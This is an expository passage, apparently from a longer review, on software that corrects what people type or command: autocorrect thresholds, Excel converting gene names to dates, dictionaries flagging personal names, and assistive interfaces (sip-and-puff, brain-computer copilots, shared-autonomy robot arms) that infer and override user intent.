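Alharbi and colleagues had more control over the software, because they asked 170 people to switch off their phones' own typing aids and copy phrases using simulated autocorrection and prediction. Autocorrection had no significant effect on typing speed. Prediction saved an average of 3.43 characters per phrase but added about two seconds compared with typing the word. The simulated autocorrection compared spellings and ignored where each tap landed, so it was cruder than the decoders described above, and a better decoder might have produced a gain.

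Fixing a wrong autocorrection took an average of 5.5 seconds. At the average speed in Palin and colleagues' study, that is enough time to type three words.

With such a delay, Horvitz's threshold depends on how much time a right correction saves. Suppose a person takes four seconds to fix a typo by hand. A right correction then saves four seconds and a wrong one loses 5.5, so the keyboard should correct when it is more than 58% sure. If the person would have left most typos alone, and a right correction saves only half a second on average, the threshold rises to 92%. Lost time also doesn't capture all the harm, since a person who doesn't notice that "far" was changed to "fat" loses none. The harm can last longer when software alters names or data.

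### Marking a word as deliberate

A language model makes a keyboard more accurate on predictable text but less accurate on unpredictable text. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues recorded 16 people typing English phrases and random strings of characters, then replayed the taps with the language model on and off. For the centroid keyboard, the language model halved the error rate on English phrases, from 6.04% to 3.02%, but more than doubled it on random strings, from 3.55% to 7.78%. A keyboard can switch the language model off in a password field, but it has no similar cue when someone types a foreign name in an English sentence.

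People often know when a word they are typing is unusual. Weir and colleagues asked 28 people whether autocorrection would change each of 20 phrases, some containing slang, names or foreign words, and then typed the phrases into three phones to check. The participants were good at recognising phrases that the phones would change, but they also expected changes to many phrases that the phones left alone.

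In the ForceType system, a person presses harder to show, before any correction, that they mean what they are typing. The system divides a constant by the pressure to set the width of the bell curve of probability around each tap. A firm press therefore narrows the curve, leaving neighbouring keys with little probability.

In the earlier example, a tap in the exact centre of "i" still produced "dog" over "dig" by about 270 to 1. If the person presses twice as hard, the standard deviation falls from half a key width to a quarter, and the tap's score for "o" drops from 0.135 to 0.0003. "Dig" then wins by about 1.5 to 1. The language model is unchanged, but it has less influence on the result when the press is firm.

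Weir and colleagues tested ForceType with 16 people but excluded one whose taps rarely hit the right key. Half the text messages that participants copied contained a word missing from the dictionary. People with pressure control had to correct 10.86% of words by hand, compared with 19.48% for people using a fixed setting. They also typed faster, at 19.2 words per minute instead of 15.4.

These are large gains, but the conditions favoured ForceType. The researchers used a modified touchpad with a small display that did not preview corrections, and the messages were full of words that autocorrection would get wrong. The paper also gives the spread at average pressure as half a key width in one place and a full key width in another. If the fixed keyboard used the wider spread, it would have corrected more aggressively at normal pressure, and some of ForceType's advantage would come from that.

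An ordinary touchscreen can also approximate pressure. In *Pseudo-Pressure Detection and Its Use in Predictive Text Entry on Touchscreens*, Arif and Stuerzlinger estimated pressure from the timing and position of touches and could distinguish at least two levels. Their keyboard let people bypass a wrong prediction by pressing harder.

More often, a person rejects a correction after the keyboard has made it, by deleting it and retyping the word. Unless the keyboard treats the second attempt differently, it will make the same correction again. In the ForceType study, as on phones of the time, deleting part of a word switched autocorrection off until the next word. The deletion serves as evidence that the person meant what they typed, but it comes only after the correction has interrupted them.

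A personal dictionary can prevent further false corrections. Ouyang and colleagues describe an additional language model that stores words and phrases the user has typed, along with names from their contacts. A surname missing from the main dictionary then becomes a candidate with its own prior probability. They argue that people rarely need more than 100,000 words, but that the words they need may differ from person to person.

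A keyboard that learns from past typing can also learn the user's mistakes. Participants in Palin and colleagues' study left errors in about 2.3% of the text they submitted. If the keyboard learns new words too readily, it could stop correcting a typo, but if it waits for many repetitions, it will keep changing a new friend's name.

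## When software corrects what was typed on purpose

A person typing can at least see when a phone changes a friend's name. Spreadsheets have made similar false corrections to genetic data since at least 2004, usually without anyone noticing.

Geneticists refer to human genes by short symbols. SEPT2 stands for septin 2, and MARCH1 for "membrane associated ring finger 1". With its default settings, Microsoft Excel treats these symbols as dates and displays them as "2-Sep" and "1-Mar". *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004), the first paper to describe the problem, reported that the date conversion affected at least 30 gene names. Excel also turns some identifiers into numbers. It reads "2310009E13", a label from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, as scientific notation for 2310009 followed by 13 zeros. At least 2,000 identifiers, counting RIKEN's labels, were vulnerable to this error.

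### What is left in the cell

Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900. If someone typed SEPT2 in 2016, the cell would contain the number 42615, which Excel displays as "2-Sep". Changing the cell's format to text then gives "42615", not "SEPT2", because Excel has not kept the original text.

Someone who knows that the column lists genes can often work out the original name. *Gene Updater* (Koh, Ooi and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that does this automatically. In a list of human genes, "Sep-02" must have been SEPT2, but "Mar-01" could have been MARCH1 or MARC1, which have different functions. The program asks the user to choose, and the user can do so only if the file has other information about the gene.

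Excel makes the change without any notice, so most people never try to repair the list. The conversion can happen when they open a text file, before they type anything. Bruford, Braschi and colleagues (2022) say in *The importance of being the HGNC* that users often had lists of tens of thousands of genes and didn't know the conversion was occurring. The researchers belong to the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which assigns the official symbols for human genes, and they count 27 symbols that needed replacing. In a list of the roughly 19,000 human genes that code for proteins, that is about one row in 700.

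### How many papers contain the errors

*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) examines the Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. The researchers' script looked for columns with at least five gene symbols in the first 20 rows, then searched those columns for dates and numbers in scientific notation. The researchers opened every suspect file to check it. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6%) had errors. In 166 of the 987 damaged files, nothing else could identify the original genes.

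Five years later, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues searched a much wider set of open-access articles, from 2014 to 2020, for *Gene name errors* (2021). They found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. The share stayed between 28% and 33% every year, so the attention the 2016 survey received had no visible effect.

The higher figure doesn't show that the problem grew. The newer script also detected five-digit numbers such as 42615, which the older one missed, but these accounted for about 16% of a sample of damaged files. Removing them would lower 30.9% only to about 26%. The wider choice of journals probably explains much of the remaining difference.

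Koh and colleagues checked files from 11 journals in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 of the 81 that contained gene symbols. The sample was small, and 18 of the 28 files came from one journal, *Nature Communications*. All three surveys counted a paper or file as affected if it had even one converted gene name, and they excluded papers without gene lists.

The surveys did not test whether the errors had led anyone to a wrong conclusion. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge an argument that such errors rarely affect a paper's findings. The risk is greater for people who reuse the data. Programs that look for biological processes in a gene list match each symbol against a database, so a gene whose symbol has been changed to a date drops out of the analysis. Losing several septins this way could make a process such as cell division look less important than it is.

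### Renaming the genes, then adding a setting

The HGNC dealt with the problem by renaming the 27 genes. Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Genenames.org* that advising people to change their Excel settings clearly could not solve it. After consulting researchers who worked on the genes, the committee changed SEPT2 to SEPTIN2, MARCH1 to MARCHF1 and MARC1 to MTARC1.

This was a considerable concession, because the committee tries to keep symbols stable. Tweedie and colleagues warn that changing a symbol can cause confusion and, if the gene is linked to disease, could even lead to a wrong diagnosis. Renaming also left the old symbols in existing papers and did little to protect gene names in other organisms. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names, from 104 species and strains, that Excel still converted to dates.

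Microsoft later let users switch the conversions off. Fifadra announced the setting on behalf of the Excel team in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, on 19 October 2023 according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Users can stop Excel from turning letters and digits into dates, treating an E as scientific notation, dropping leading zeros or shortening long numbers. They can also have Excel warn them before it converts data in a text file. The setting does not work while a macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, is running.

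Geneticists changed gene symbols to suit a program designed mainly for other people's work. The setting lets them turn off the conversions instead, but only after they find out that it exists, since the conversions remain on by default. It also applies to the program and not to the file, so a colleague with the default settings can still damage the same list unless it uses the new symbols.

Spreadsheet makers could have chosen a different default. When Abeysooriya and colleagues tested four programs in 2021, LibreOffice and Gnumeric left gene names alone, while Excel and Google Sheets converted them whether the researchers typed them, pasted them or opened them in a text file. All three surveys predate Microsoft's setting, so they can't show whether it has reduced the errors.

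### Why a rare intention looks like a mistake

*Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* traces the problem to the origins of spreadsheets in business and finance, where something that looks like a date usually is one. Excel's rule acts like a prior that SEPT2 almost always means a day in September, though the rule may not calculate probabilities.

Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 people who type "SEPT2" mean the date and 10 mean the gene. A program that always converts it is right 99% of the time but wrong every time for people who mean the gene. Horvitz's threshold would still allow the conversion unless a wrong one did more than 99 times as much harm as a right one did good.

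Software could use the surrounding entries to distinguish the two groups. If the cells above contain gene symbols such as TP53 and NCF1, the entry is probably not a date. If those neighbours are, say, 50,000 times more likely in a column of genes than in a column of dates, the odds shift from 99 to 1 in favour of the date to about 500 to 1 in favour of the gene. But Excel converted symbols even in columns that contained only gene names.

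The software may also have used the wrong language as context. Abeysooriya and colleagues found the gene AGO2 converted to 2 August, possibly on computers set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, in which August is "agosto". TAMM41 apparently became a date in January because January is "tammikuu" in Finnish.

Spelling programs make the same kind of error with surnames. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) describes a method that, at some settings, changed "Beatty" to "Beauty" and "Riddle" to "Middle". The method tended to repeat these errors throughout a text, because a name that occurs once is likely to occur again.

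That repetition should have counted as evidence for the name. Suppose "beauty" is 100,000 times more common than "Beatty", and one attempt in 10,000 to type "beauty" comes out as "Beatty". The first time "Beatty" appears, it is 10 times more likely to be a typo than the name. But the chance of making that typo twice in a row is one in 100 million, if the typos are independent. If a writer who mentions Beatty once is almost certain to do so again, the second occurrence makes the name 1,000 times more likely than the typo. A program that judges each word separately would still treat the second "Beatty" as a probable typo.

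Newer correctors that learn from large collections of text can also replace one name with another. *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023) reports that some neural models changed a misspelled place name to the name of a different place. The writer had made a real mistake, but the model's version was further from what they meant.

### Personal names and dialects

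In March 2024 a British campaign called I Am Not A Typo began asking technology companies to stop treating people's names as errors. Creative Moment's *'I Am Not A Typo' calls for tech giants to correct autocorrect* reports that the campaign checked the names given to children in England and Wales in 2021, leaving out any with fewer than three occurrences, against Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary. The dictionary marked 5,492 of the 13,532 names as wrong, which gave the campaign its main figure of 41%. The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024) reports that a similar test on names from Northern Ireland gave 42%.

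These figures count names rather than children, so a name given to three babies carries as much weight as one given to 3,000, and most names on such a list are rare. According to Cambrian News, the dictionary marked only seven of the 100 most common girls' names in Wales, so the share of children affected was probably far below 41%. The test also measured how often the software underlined names, not how often it replaced them.

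Rarity alone doesn't explain the results. The dictionary rejected Esmae, a name given to 2,328 girls in England and Wales between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel, which only 36 babies received. Nigel is more common among older men, so it belongs in a dictionary for people who write mostly about adults, but the dictionary could include both names. The main drawback of adding Esmae is that the program will miss an occasional misspelling of Esme.

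Hyphen's *I'm not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?* (2024), a campaigner's own account, says that the rejected names are often African or Asian. Some were Irish or Welsh. This pattern is plausible if the dictionary reflects an older or less varied population, but the campaign's published figures do not give an error rate for each group.

Microsoft has since added hundreds of names to the dictionary and improved its software's ability to recognise likely names that are not listed, according to Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)*. When the campaign repeated its test, the dictionary marked only 2% of names as errors. That is a large improvement, but Microsoft had used official baby-name data as a guide, and the campaign tested the dictionary on the same kind of data. The rate may be higher for adults born abroad, whose names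 could be missing from British birth records.

There is less evidence about dialect. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants said the tools failed to recognise common names and expressions from African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own vocabulary and grammar. Some found the corrections hurtful or alienating, although many also valued the tools for making their writing look more professional. The researchers recruited partly through the lead researcher's social networks and did not measure error rates, so the study is better evidence of how false corrections feel than of how common they are.

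It also complicates the obvious remedy of giving each group its own prior. Participants were uncomfortable when software tried to imitate the dialect, because it seemed to make assumptions about them. Learning from the words each person uses avoids that problem better than guessing their dialect from their race.

### Seeing, undoing and refusing a correction

How much harm a false correction does depends on whether people can see it, get the original back and stop it from happening again.

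| Case | Can the person see it? | Can they get the original back? | Can they refuse it for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spelling checker underlines a name | Yes | The text has not changed | Yes, by adding the name to the dictionary |
| A phone replaces a name | Yes, if they are looking | Yes, by retyping it | Often, once the phone learns the name |
| Excel converts a gene name, with default settings | Easily missed in a long list | Not from the cell | Only by switching the conversion off |
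| Excel opens a text file with the optional warning on | Yes, before the conversion | Yes, by opening the file without converting | Yes, except in macros |

An underline can still upset people. The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024) quotes a campaign supporter who said autocorrect "recalls the mocking I received in childhood". But an underline leaves the name as typed, whereas autocorrect can replace it with an embarrassing word. It changed the names of two campaign members, Dhruti and Rashmi, to "Dorito" and "Sashimi".

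A program can therefore mark far more words than it changes. *SinSpell* (2021), a spelling checker for Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, marks every word it doesn't recognise. It is intended for government documents, and it replaces only a short list of words that are very unlikely to be correct there and that have one very likely correction.

Users can sometimes still recover the original. If Excel converts a gene list as it opens a text file, the file on disk still contains the right symbols until someone saves the converted version over it.

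Being able to refuse a correction permanently matters most for words people use all the time. If a phone changes someone's name ten times a day, and each repair takes the 5.5 seconds that Alharbi and colleagues measured, she spends more than five hours a year on repairs. Adding the name to her personal dictionary stops this on her phone but not on the phones of people who write to her, which is why the campaign asked Microsoft to change the dictionary that all its users share.

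## Repairing unintended commands from sip-and-puff and brain-signal interfaces

Some people who cannot use their hands steer a wheelchair or a robot with a sip-and-puff device, a straw that registers four commands: a hard sip, a soft sip, a hard puff and a soft puff. It is often the only controller that people with severe motor impairments can operate. People who cannot use their hands have fewer ways to reject an unwanted correction than someone typing on a phone, who can retype the word.

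Four commands are too few to control every movement of a robot at once, so the user controls one dimension at a time. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) uses a simulated robot that can move along two axes or rotate, with a separate mode for each axis and for rotation. Two commands move the robot one way or the other in the current mode, and the other two switch to the next or previous mode.

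When a sip-and-puff user both switches modes and moves a robot by breath, a small slip can have a very different result from the one the user wanted. If hard breaths switch modes and soft ones move the robot, a puff that is too weak moves the robot when the user wanted to change mode. Breath is hard to regulate, and stress, fatigue or saliva in the straw makes errors more likely.

The shortage of commands also hurts performance. In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues limited a joystick and a set of head switches to the same few commands as the sip-and-puff device. People then performed worse with both, and the differences between the three controllers largely disappeared.

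### Separating the intended breath from the measured one

Gopinath and colleagues model a user's commands as a noisy channel with two stages. The first leads from the action the user wants to the breath she intends to give, and an error occurs here if she forgets which breath produces that action. The second leads from the intended breath to the one the device measures, and here she may remember the right breath but fail to produce it. Programs that share control with a person usually assume that the measured signal is what the person meant.

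They measured both kinds of error for each user. In the first test, the screen showed a robot action and the user had five seconds to select the right breath. In the second, it showed the name of a breath, such as "soft puff", and the user had five seconds to produce it, with no feedback.

Write a for the action the user wants, i for the intended breath and m for the measured one. The program combines the two sets of probabilities as follows:

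P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × Σᵢ P(m | i) × P(i | a)

The sum runs over every breath the user might have intended. The first test gives P(i | a), and the second gives P(m | i). The prior, P(a), is based on the robot's position and assumes that a trained user tends to choose the best next action.

Suppose the robot has reached a corner and the user needs to switch mode before it can turn. The command for switching is a hard puff, but the device measures a soft puff, which moves the robot forward. For simplicity, assume that the user might want only these two actions and that the device never mistakes a sip for a puff.

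When she wants to switch, she chooses a hard puff 90% of the time and a soft puff 2% of the time. The interface reads her hard puffs as soft 20% of the time and her soft puffs correctly 90% of the time. The chance that it measures a soft puff when she wants to switch is therefore 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.198. When she wants to move forward, she chooses a soft puff 95% of the time and otherwise a sip, so the chance that it measures a soft puff is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855.

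The measured breath is therefore about four times as likely if the user meant to move forward as if they meant to switch. But if the probability of switching at this corner was 98% before the breath was measured, it is still 92% afterward.

Before it intervenes, the program measures how uncertain this result is by calculating the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one action is certain and one bit when two actions are equally likely. The entropy here is 0.41 bits, so if the threshold is 0.5 bits, the program treats the soft puff as unintended. With a prior of 90%, the posterior for switching would be only 68% and the entropy 0.91 bits, so the program would accept the soft puff and the robot would move forward.

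When the program intervenes, it can either filter the command, so the robot does nothing, or correct it, so the robot switches mode. The threshold is the same for both and doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong intervention would do. By Horvitz's rule, 92% confidence justifies a correction only if a wrong correction would do less than about 11 times as much harm as a right one would do good.

The two kinds of error also had different effects in the simulations reported in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022). When simulated users only occasionally chose the wrong breath but often made mistakes producing the one they chose, the program intervened up to 55% of the time and almost always inferred the intended command correctly. When their choice of breath was mostly random, it never intervened, probably because a random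 choice carries little information about the action the user wants and so left the program's estimate too uncertain. The program is best suited to people who know the controls but struggle to produce the right breath.

### Why filtering was slower than no help

Gopinath and colleagues then compared correction, filtering and no help in a study of 10 people. Each participant steered the simulated robot along set paths in 12 trials under each condition, with 50 seconds for each trial.

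Participants were fastest with correction, slower with no help, and slowest with filtering. Almost all of them completed every trial with correction, which they also found less demanding. In successful trials, they used five mode switches with correction or filtering and up to 15 without help. Five was the minimum, and the program enforced it by blocking or replacing any other switches, so this result shows little about the participants' skill.

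The delay probably occurred because the three modes formed a ring. A user who was moving the robot along the first axis and wanted to rotate it could reach the rotation mode with one anticlockwise switch or two clockwise ones. Without help, a user who had switched clockwise once could switch clockwise again to get there.

Under filtering, the program blocked the clockwise switch every time because it was not the shortest route. The robot stayed in the same mode until the user worked out the other command. The filter could not distinguish an unintended breath from a deliberate but inefficient one, because its prior was based on the assumption that a trained user wants the best action. Even so, participants rated filtering as easier and more efficient than no help.

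Correction avoided the delay by replacing the command, but the task also suited it unusually well. Each point in the task had only one best action, and the program could identify it. As Gopinath acknowledges, the program immediately changed any other command into that action, so mistakes never delayed the participant. Some participants quickly realised that a wrong command worked as well as a right one.

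The study is therefore good evidence that correction saves time when the program already has the route, but much weaker evidence that the program can infer what a person wants. Every participant was told to follow the path, so nobody had a reason to make a choice that the program would overrule. The researchers could have tested the program's contribution by feeding it random breaths and counting how often the robot still reached the goal.

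Gopinath suggests switching correction off for a while if users start to rely on it, because they might otherwise lose their skill. He sees filtering as a strict way to teach people the controls, and correction as better for urgent tasks, such as crossing a road before the lights change. The study tested neither use. If a wheelchair user decided to turn back halfway across the road, the program would also need to detect her change of plan.

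The researchers designed the system for people with motor impairments, but neither their paper nor Gopinath's dissertation states whether any of the 10 participants had one. This matters because people with motor impairments may be unable to use some interfaces. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020), another study from Northwestern University, where the three researchers were based, included eight people with spinal cord injuries among its 20 participants. One of the eight could not use the joystick at all, and another could not use the head switches because of a neck brace.

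Measuring each user's errors is a sensible response to such differences. But the model's error rates are fixed, while people improve with practice and get worse as they tire. Gopinath suggests updating the rates during use or adding learning and fatigue to the model.

His dissertation also uses the model of intended and measured breaths to help identify the user's goal. When several goals remain plausible, a program nudges the robot to a position where the user's next command will reveal more about which one she wants. In another chapter, participants with and without spinal cord injuries adjusted how strongly a robot arm assisted them. That experiment tested a different kind of help, so it doesn't show how well breath correction works for people with impairments.

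### AI copilots for brain-computer interfaces

People who cannot rely on their breath or muscles may be able to use a brain-computer interface, which turns recordings of brain activity into commands for a machine. A program called a decoder estimates the intended movement from these noisy recordings. Some systems add an AI copilot, which infers the user's goal and helps achieve it.

In 2025, Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of such a copilot for a wearable interface that needs no surgery. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the copilot helps infer what the user wants and complete the task by moving a cursor or robot arm.

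The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a decoder in which a neural network extracts features from the brain signal and passes them to a Kalman filter, which estimates the intended movement. The filter predicts each movement from its previous estimate, then adjusts the prediction when a new reading arrives, giving less weight to readings that are likely to be noisy. The system keeps adapting the decoder during use.

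The copilot adds its own command to the decoded movement. This is a form of shared autonomy, in which a person and a program control one machine together. One simple way to combine their commands is to take a weighted average. For example, suppose the target is to the right and the copilot commands a movement toward it, but the decoder reads an equally large upward movement. If the copilot has 70% of the weight, the cursor heads about 23 degrees off target instead of 90.

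In Lee and colleagues' cursor task, the copilot increased the rate at which targets were reached 2.1-fold for healthy participants and 3.9-fold for a participant with paralysis. The participant with paralysis also used a robot arm to pick up blocks and put them down in sequence, succeeding 93% of the time with the copilot, but could not complete the task without it.

These gains are large, but the figures for paralysis come from one person. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) describes the participant as having paraplegia, which usually affects the legs but not the arms. The results may differ for people who cannot move their arms, who have the most to gain from such an interface.

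### How much of the control belongs to the user

A success rate of 93% does not show how much the participant contributed, because a copilot with few options could often succeed by guessing. If there were four blocks and four places to put them, a copilot that ignored the brain signal and guessed would choose the right block and place only one time in 16, so a high success rate would mean that the participant was making most of the choices. But if only one block and one place were left, the copilot could succeed without the signal.

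*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that better performance with shared autonomy can hide a loss of user control. A smoother path to the target may come from more accurate decoding of brain signals or from a copilot that controls more of the movement. The same problem affects communication interfaces, where a language model can turn a weak brain signal into a fluent sentence the user did not intend.

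One approach is to let the user choose the action while the robot handles the movement. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), users selected an object by looking at it. Actions such as "Place" and "Use" then appeared as labels over the scene, and users chose one by imagining a movement. The 18 participants used the system for drinking, opening a drawer and operating an oven, and rated its usability as good. However, all of them were healthy and the system relied heavily on their gaze, so the study shows little about how much control the brain signal alone would provide.

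In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly tested what the brain signal contributes, using recordings from monkeys and a simulated robot arm. Their system reads a goal once from a short stretch of brain activity. A separate program then carries out the whole grasp, using cameras and the position of the arm's joints.

The researchers placed three coloured cubes in front of the arm and trained the program on the same layouts with each cube as the target, so a program that ignored the brain signal would choose the right cube only a third of the time. When they swapped the signal for one recorded with a different goal, the arm's choice of cube changed to match. This is strong evidence that the signal determined the target, although the program controlled every movement towards it.

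Across 132 test scenes, the arm lifted the intended cube 69% of the time when the program received only the decoded direction (one of seven), and 81% of the time when it received a fuller pattern of 128 numbers. A further test showed that this advantage did not depend on the details of individual recordings, so it probably came from the form in which the program received the goal rather than from extra information about what the monkey wanted.

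The monkeys were recorded during separate reaching tasks and never controlled the arm, so they could not react when it chose the wrong cube. A person using the same design would also have trouble stopping a mistake, because the system reads the goal once and keeps it until the attempt ends. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* recommends limiting how much a copilot does, letting users override it and recording how often they do. But a low override rate is reassuring only if overriding is easy. If a person can object only through the signal the system just misread, the copilot may overrule the objection too.

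## Robot arms that infer the goal of an unsteady operator

To pick up food with a fork, a robot arm must reach the right point in space and hold the fork at the right angle. This involves six values, three for position and three for orientation, but an ordinary joystick controls only two at a time. Someone using the Kinova MICO, a commercial arm for people with disabilities, therefore presses a button to switch among three modes. Pushing the joystick in the wrong mode may tilt the fork instead of moving it, and an unsteady hand adds further errors.

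*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes eating as one of the most important tasks for an assistive robot arm. But it cites interviews with current users, who generally didn't try to eat with their robot arms because it took too much effort.

The program that repaired breath commands judged each command separately. A program that infers which object the person wants can help with the whole reach, even when many of the individual commands are poor. This idea goes back to at least 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for handling radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's movements were imprecise.

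### Mixing two commands according to confidence

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many kinds of assistance follow one scheme, which they call policy blending. The program predicts the person's goal and works out how the arm should move to reach it. It then mixes the person's command, U, with its own, P:

Arm's next move = (1 − α)U + αP

Here α is the program's share of control. At 0 the person steers alone, and at 1 the program does. The rule that sets α is called arbitration, and Dragan and Srinivasa argue that it should depend on how confident the program is in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence is

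c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 30 cm and the hand is 12 cm from a cup, confidence is 0.6.

The simplest way to predict the goal is to choose the nearest object. A better way takes account of the path so far, using the same assumption of noisy rationality that the wheelchair example used for a single push:

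P(g | path) ∝ P(g) × exp(−detour)

Measured by distance, the detour for each possible goal is the length of the path so far, plus the shortest distance left to that goal, minus the shortest distance to it from the start. Suppose a cup was 30 cm from the hand at the start and a bottle was 50 cm away. The hand has moved 20 cm, and now the cup is 20 cm away and the bottle 32 cm. The cup is still nearer, but its detour is 10 cm and the bottle's is only 2 cm. If every 5 cm of detour makes a goal about 2.7 times less likely, and both objects were equally likely at the start, the bottle is now about five times as likely as the cup.

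An unsteady hand can make this method predict the wrong object. If the cup stands directly in front of the bottle, a straight reach fits both equally well until the hand gets to the cup. A small wobble is a larger detour from the route to the cup than from the longer route to the bottle, so it shifts the prediction toward the bottle.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Policy blending needs a single predicted goal, and in a cluttered scene the goal may stay unclear until the robot's hand has almost reached it. When Javdani and colleagues tested blending on a feeding task, the system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and it helped for only 31% of the time.

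Their own method keeps a probability for every goal and helps with all of them at once, in proportion. At each moment, the program chooses the action a that minimizes

Σ P(g) × Q(x, u, a; g)

The sum is over the goals. Q is the total remaining cost if the goal is g, the arm is at x, the person has just given command u and the program responds with action a. An action that brings the arm closer to every likely goal has a low expected cost, even if the program cannot determine which goal is right.

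An exact solution would also have to account for all the information the program might receive later, which takes too much computation. Javdani and colleagues instead use hindsight optimization, a shortcut that assumes the goal will be known immediately after the program's next action. This makes the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second. Unlike Gopinath's nudging program, however, this one never moves the arm just to find out what the person wants. The researchers accept this drawback because the person keeps giving commands anyway.

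The program updates its probabilities from the person's commands alone, so it doesn't count its own movements as evidence of the goal.

### Two cups and one shaky hand

An invented example shows how the two methods differ. Two cups stand 20 cm apart, and the arm starts 40 cm back from them, midway between the two. The person wants the right-hand cup. Suppose the blending program predicts that the person wants the nearest cup, measures its confidence by distance with D set to 30 cm, and sets α equal to that confidence. Suppose also that the other program's remaining cost is the remaining distance.

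At the start, both cups are about 41 cm away. This is more than 30 cm, so the blending program gives no help. The hindsight program assigns the cups equal probability, but it still pushes forward at nearly full strength because moving 1 cm forward brings the arm about 0.97 cm closer to both.

Suppose a tremor has left the hand 1 cm to the left of the midpoint between the cups. The left cup is 9 cm away, so the blending program predicts that cup with a confidence of 0.7. If the person pushes right at full strength, their push contributes 0.3 to the right and the program contributes 0.7 to the left, so the arm moves left. The hindsight program still assigns equal probability to the cups when the hand reaches this point, so it doesn't pull either way. If the push to the right then raises the probability of the right cup to 80%, the program adds a pull of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, in the direction the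 person wants.

| Position of the hand | Blending, with confidence based on distance | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm back from the cups | No help | Moves toward both cups |
| Between the cups, before a push | Pulls toward the nearer, wrong cup | No pull |
| Between the cups, after a push to the right | Still moves toward the wrong cup | Helps toward the right cup |

A blending program can pull the arm the wrong way when it measures confidence by distance. It could avoid this by comparing the probabilities of the two cups instead, but then it would give no help during the approach, because neither cup would be clearly more likely to be the target.

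### Faster help that people did not always prefer

Javdani and colleagues compared the two methods in two studies. In the first, 10 people with experience in robotics used a pair of joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They were faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimization, and both differences were statistically significant.

Participants recognised that hindsight optimization was faster, but they felt less in control. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to use it at 4.1 and blending at 4.9. Asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), they gave an average answer of 2.9. These preferences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 10 people. One participant learned to work faster with hindsight optimization but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

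The joystick recordings suggest why users disagreed. Some people who liked hindsight optimization let it do most of the steering and used the joystick only to indicate the object they wanted. People who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance, probably because it took a different route from the one they intended.

The second study used the harder task of positioning a fork above one of three bites of food. Each of 23 able-bodied participants made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization, and full autonomy, in which the program chose the bite. The researchers left out one person who had not understood the instructions.

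People succeeded more often and finished sooner with hindsight optimization than with blending or direct control. Eight of the 22 never had to switch modes when using it. Blending was not significantly better than direct control in success, time or mode switches. The slowest part of the task was turning the fork to point downward. This came at the beginning, before the blending program could confidently predict which bite the person wanted. All three bites required the same turn, so hindsight optimization could help with it immediately.

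This time participants ranked hindsight optimization above blending, although they again felt less in control with it. The most likely explanation is that people accept a loss of control when a task is hard enough. Dragan and Srinivasa had proposed the same explanation for earlier conflicting results. In a study by You and Hauser, people preferred full autonomy for a complicated simulated task, while in one by Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control for grasping objects.

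However, participants did not rank hindsight optimization significantly above direct control, so the study doesn't show that they preferred it to having no help. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but on average they ranked it below direct control, although this difference wasn't significant either. One participant complained that full autonomy had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

The feeding study also exposed a fault in hindsight optimization. The camera sometimes gave the wrong position for a bite, and the program then kept moving the fork back there while the person tried to correct it.

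### How strongly to help when the guess may be wrong

Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much such mistakes matter. Eight students controlled a robot by moving their arms in front of a tracking camera. Each trial had two objects on the table, and the researchers asked for the farther one. In half the trials, they gave the program the correct goal. In the other half, it predicted the nearest object, so it was wrong until the person moved close enough to the right one. They also varied whether the target was easy to reach or at the limit of the person's range.

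Each person did each kind of task with both timid and aggressive assistance. The timid program took a larger share of control as its confidence rose, but never took over completely. The aggressive program took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

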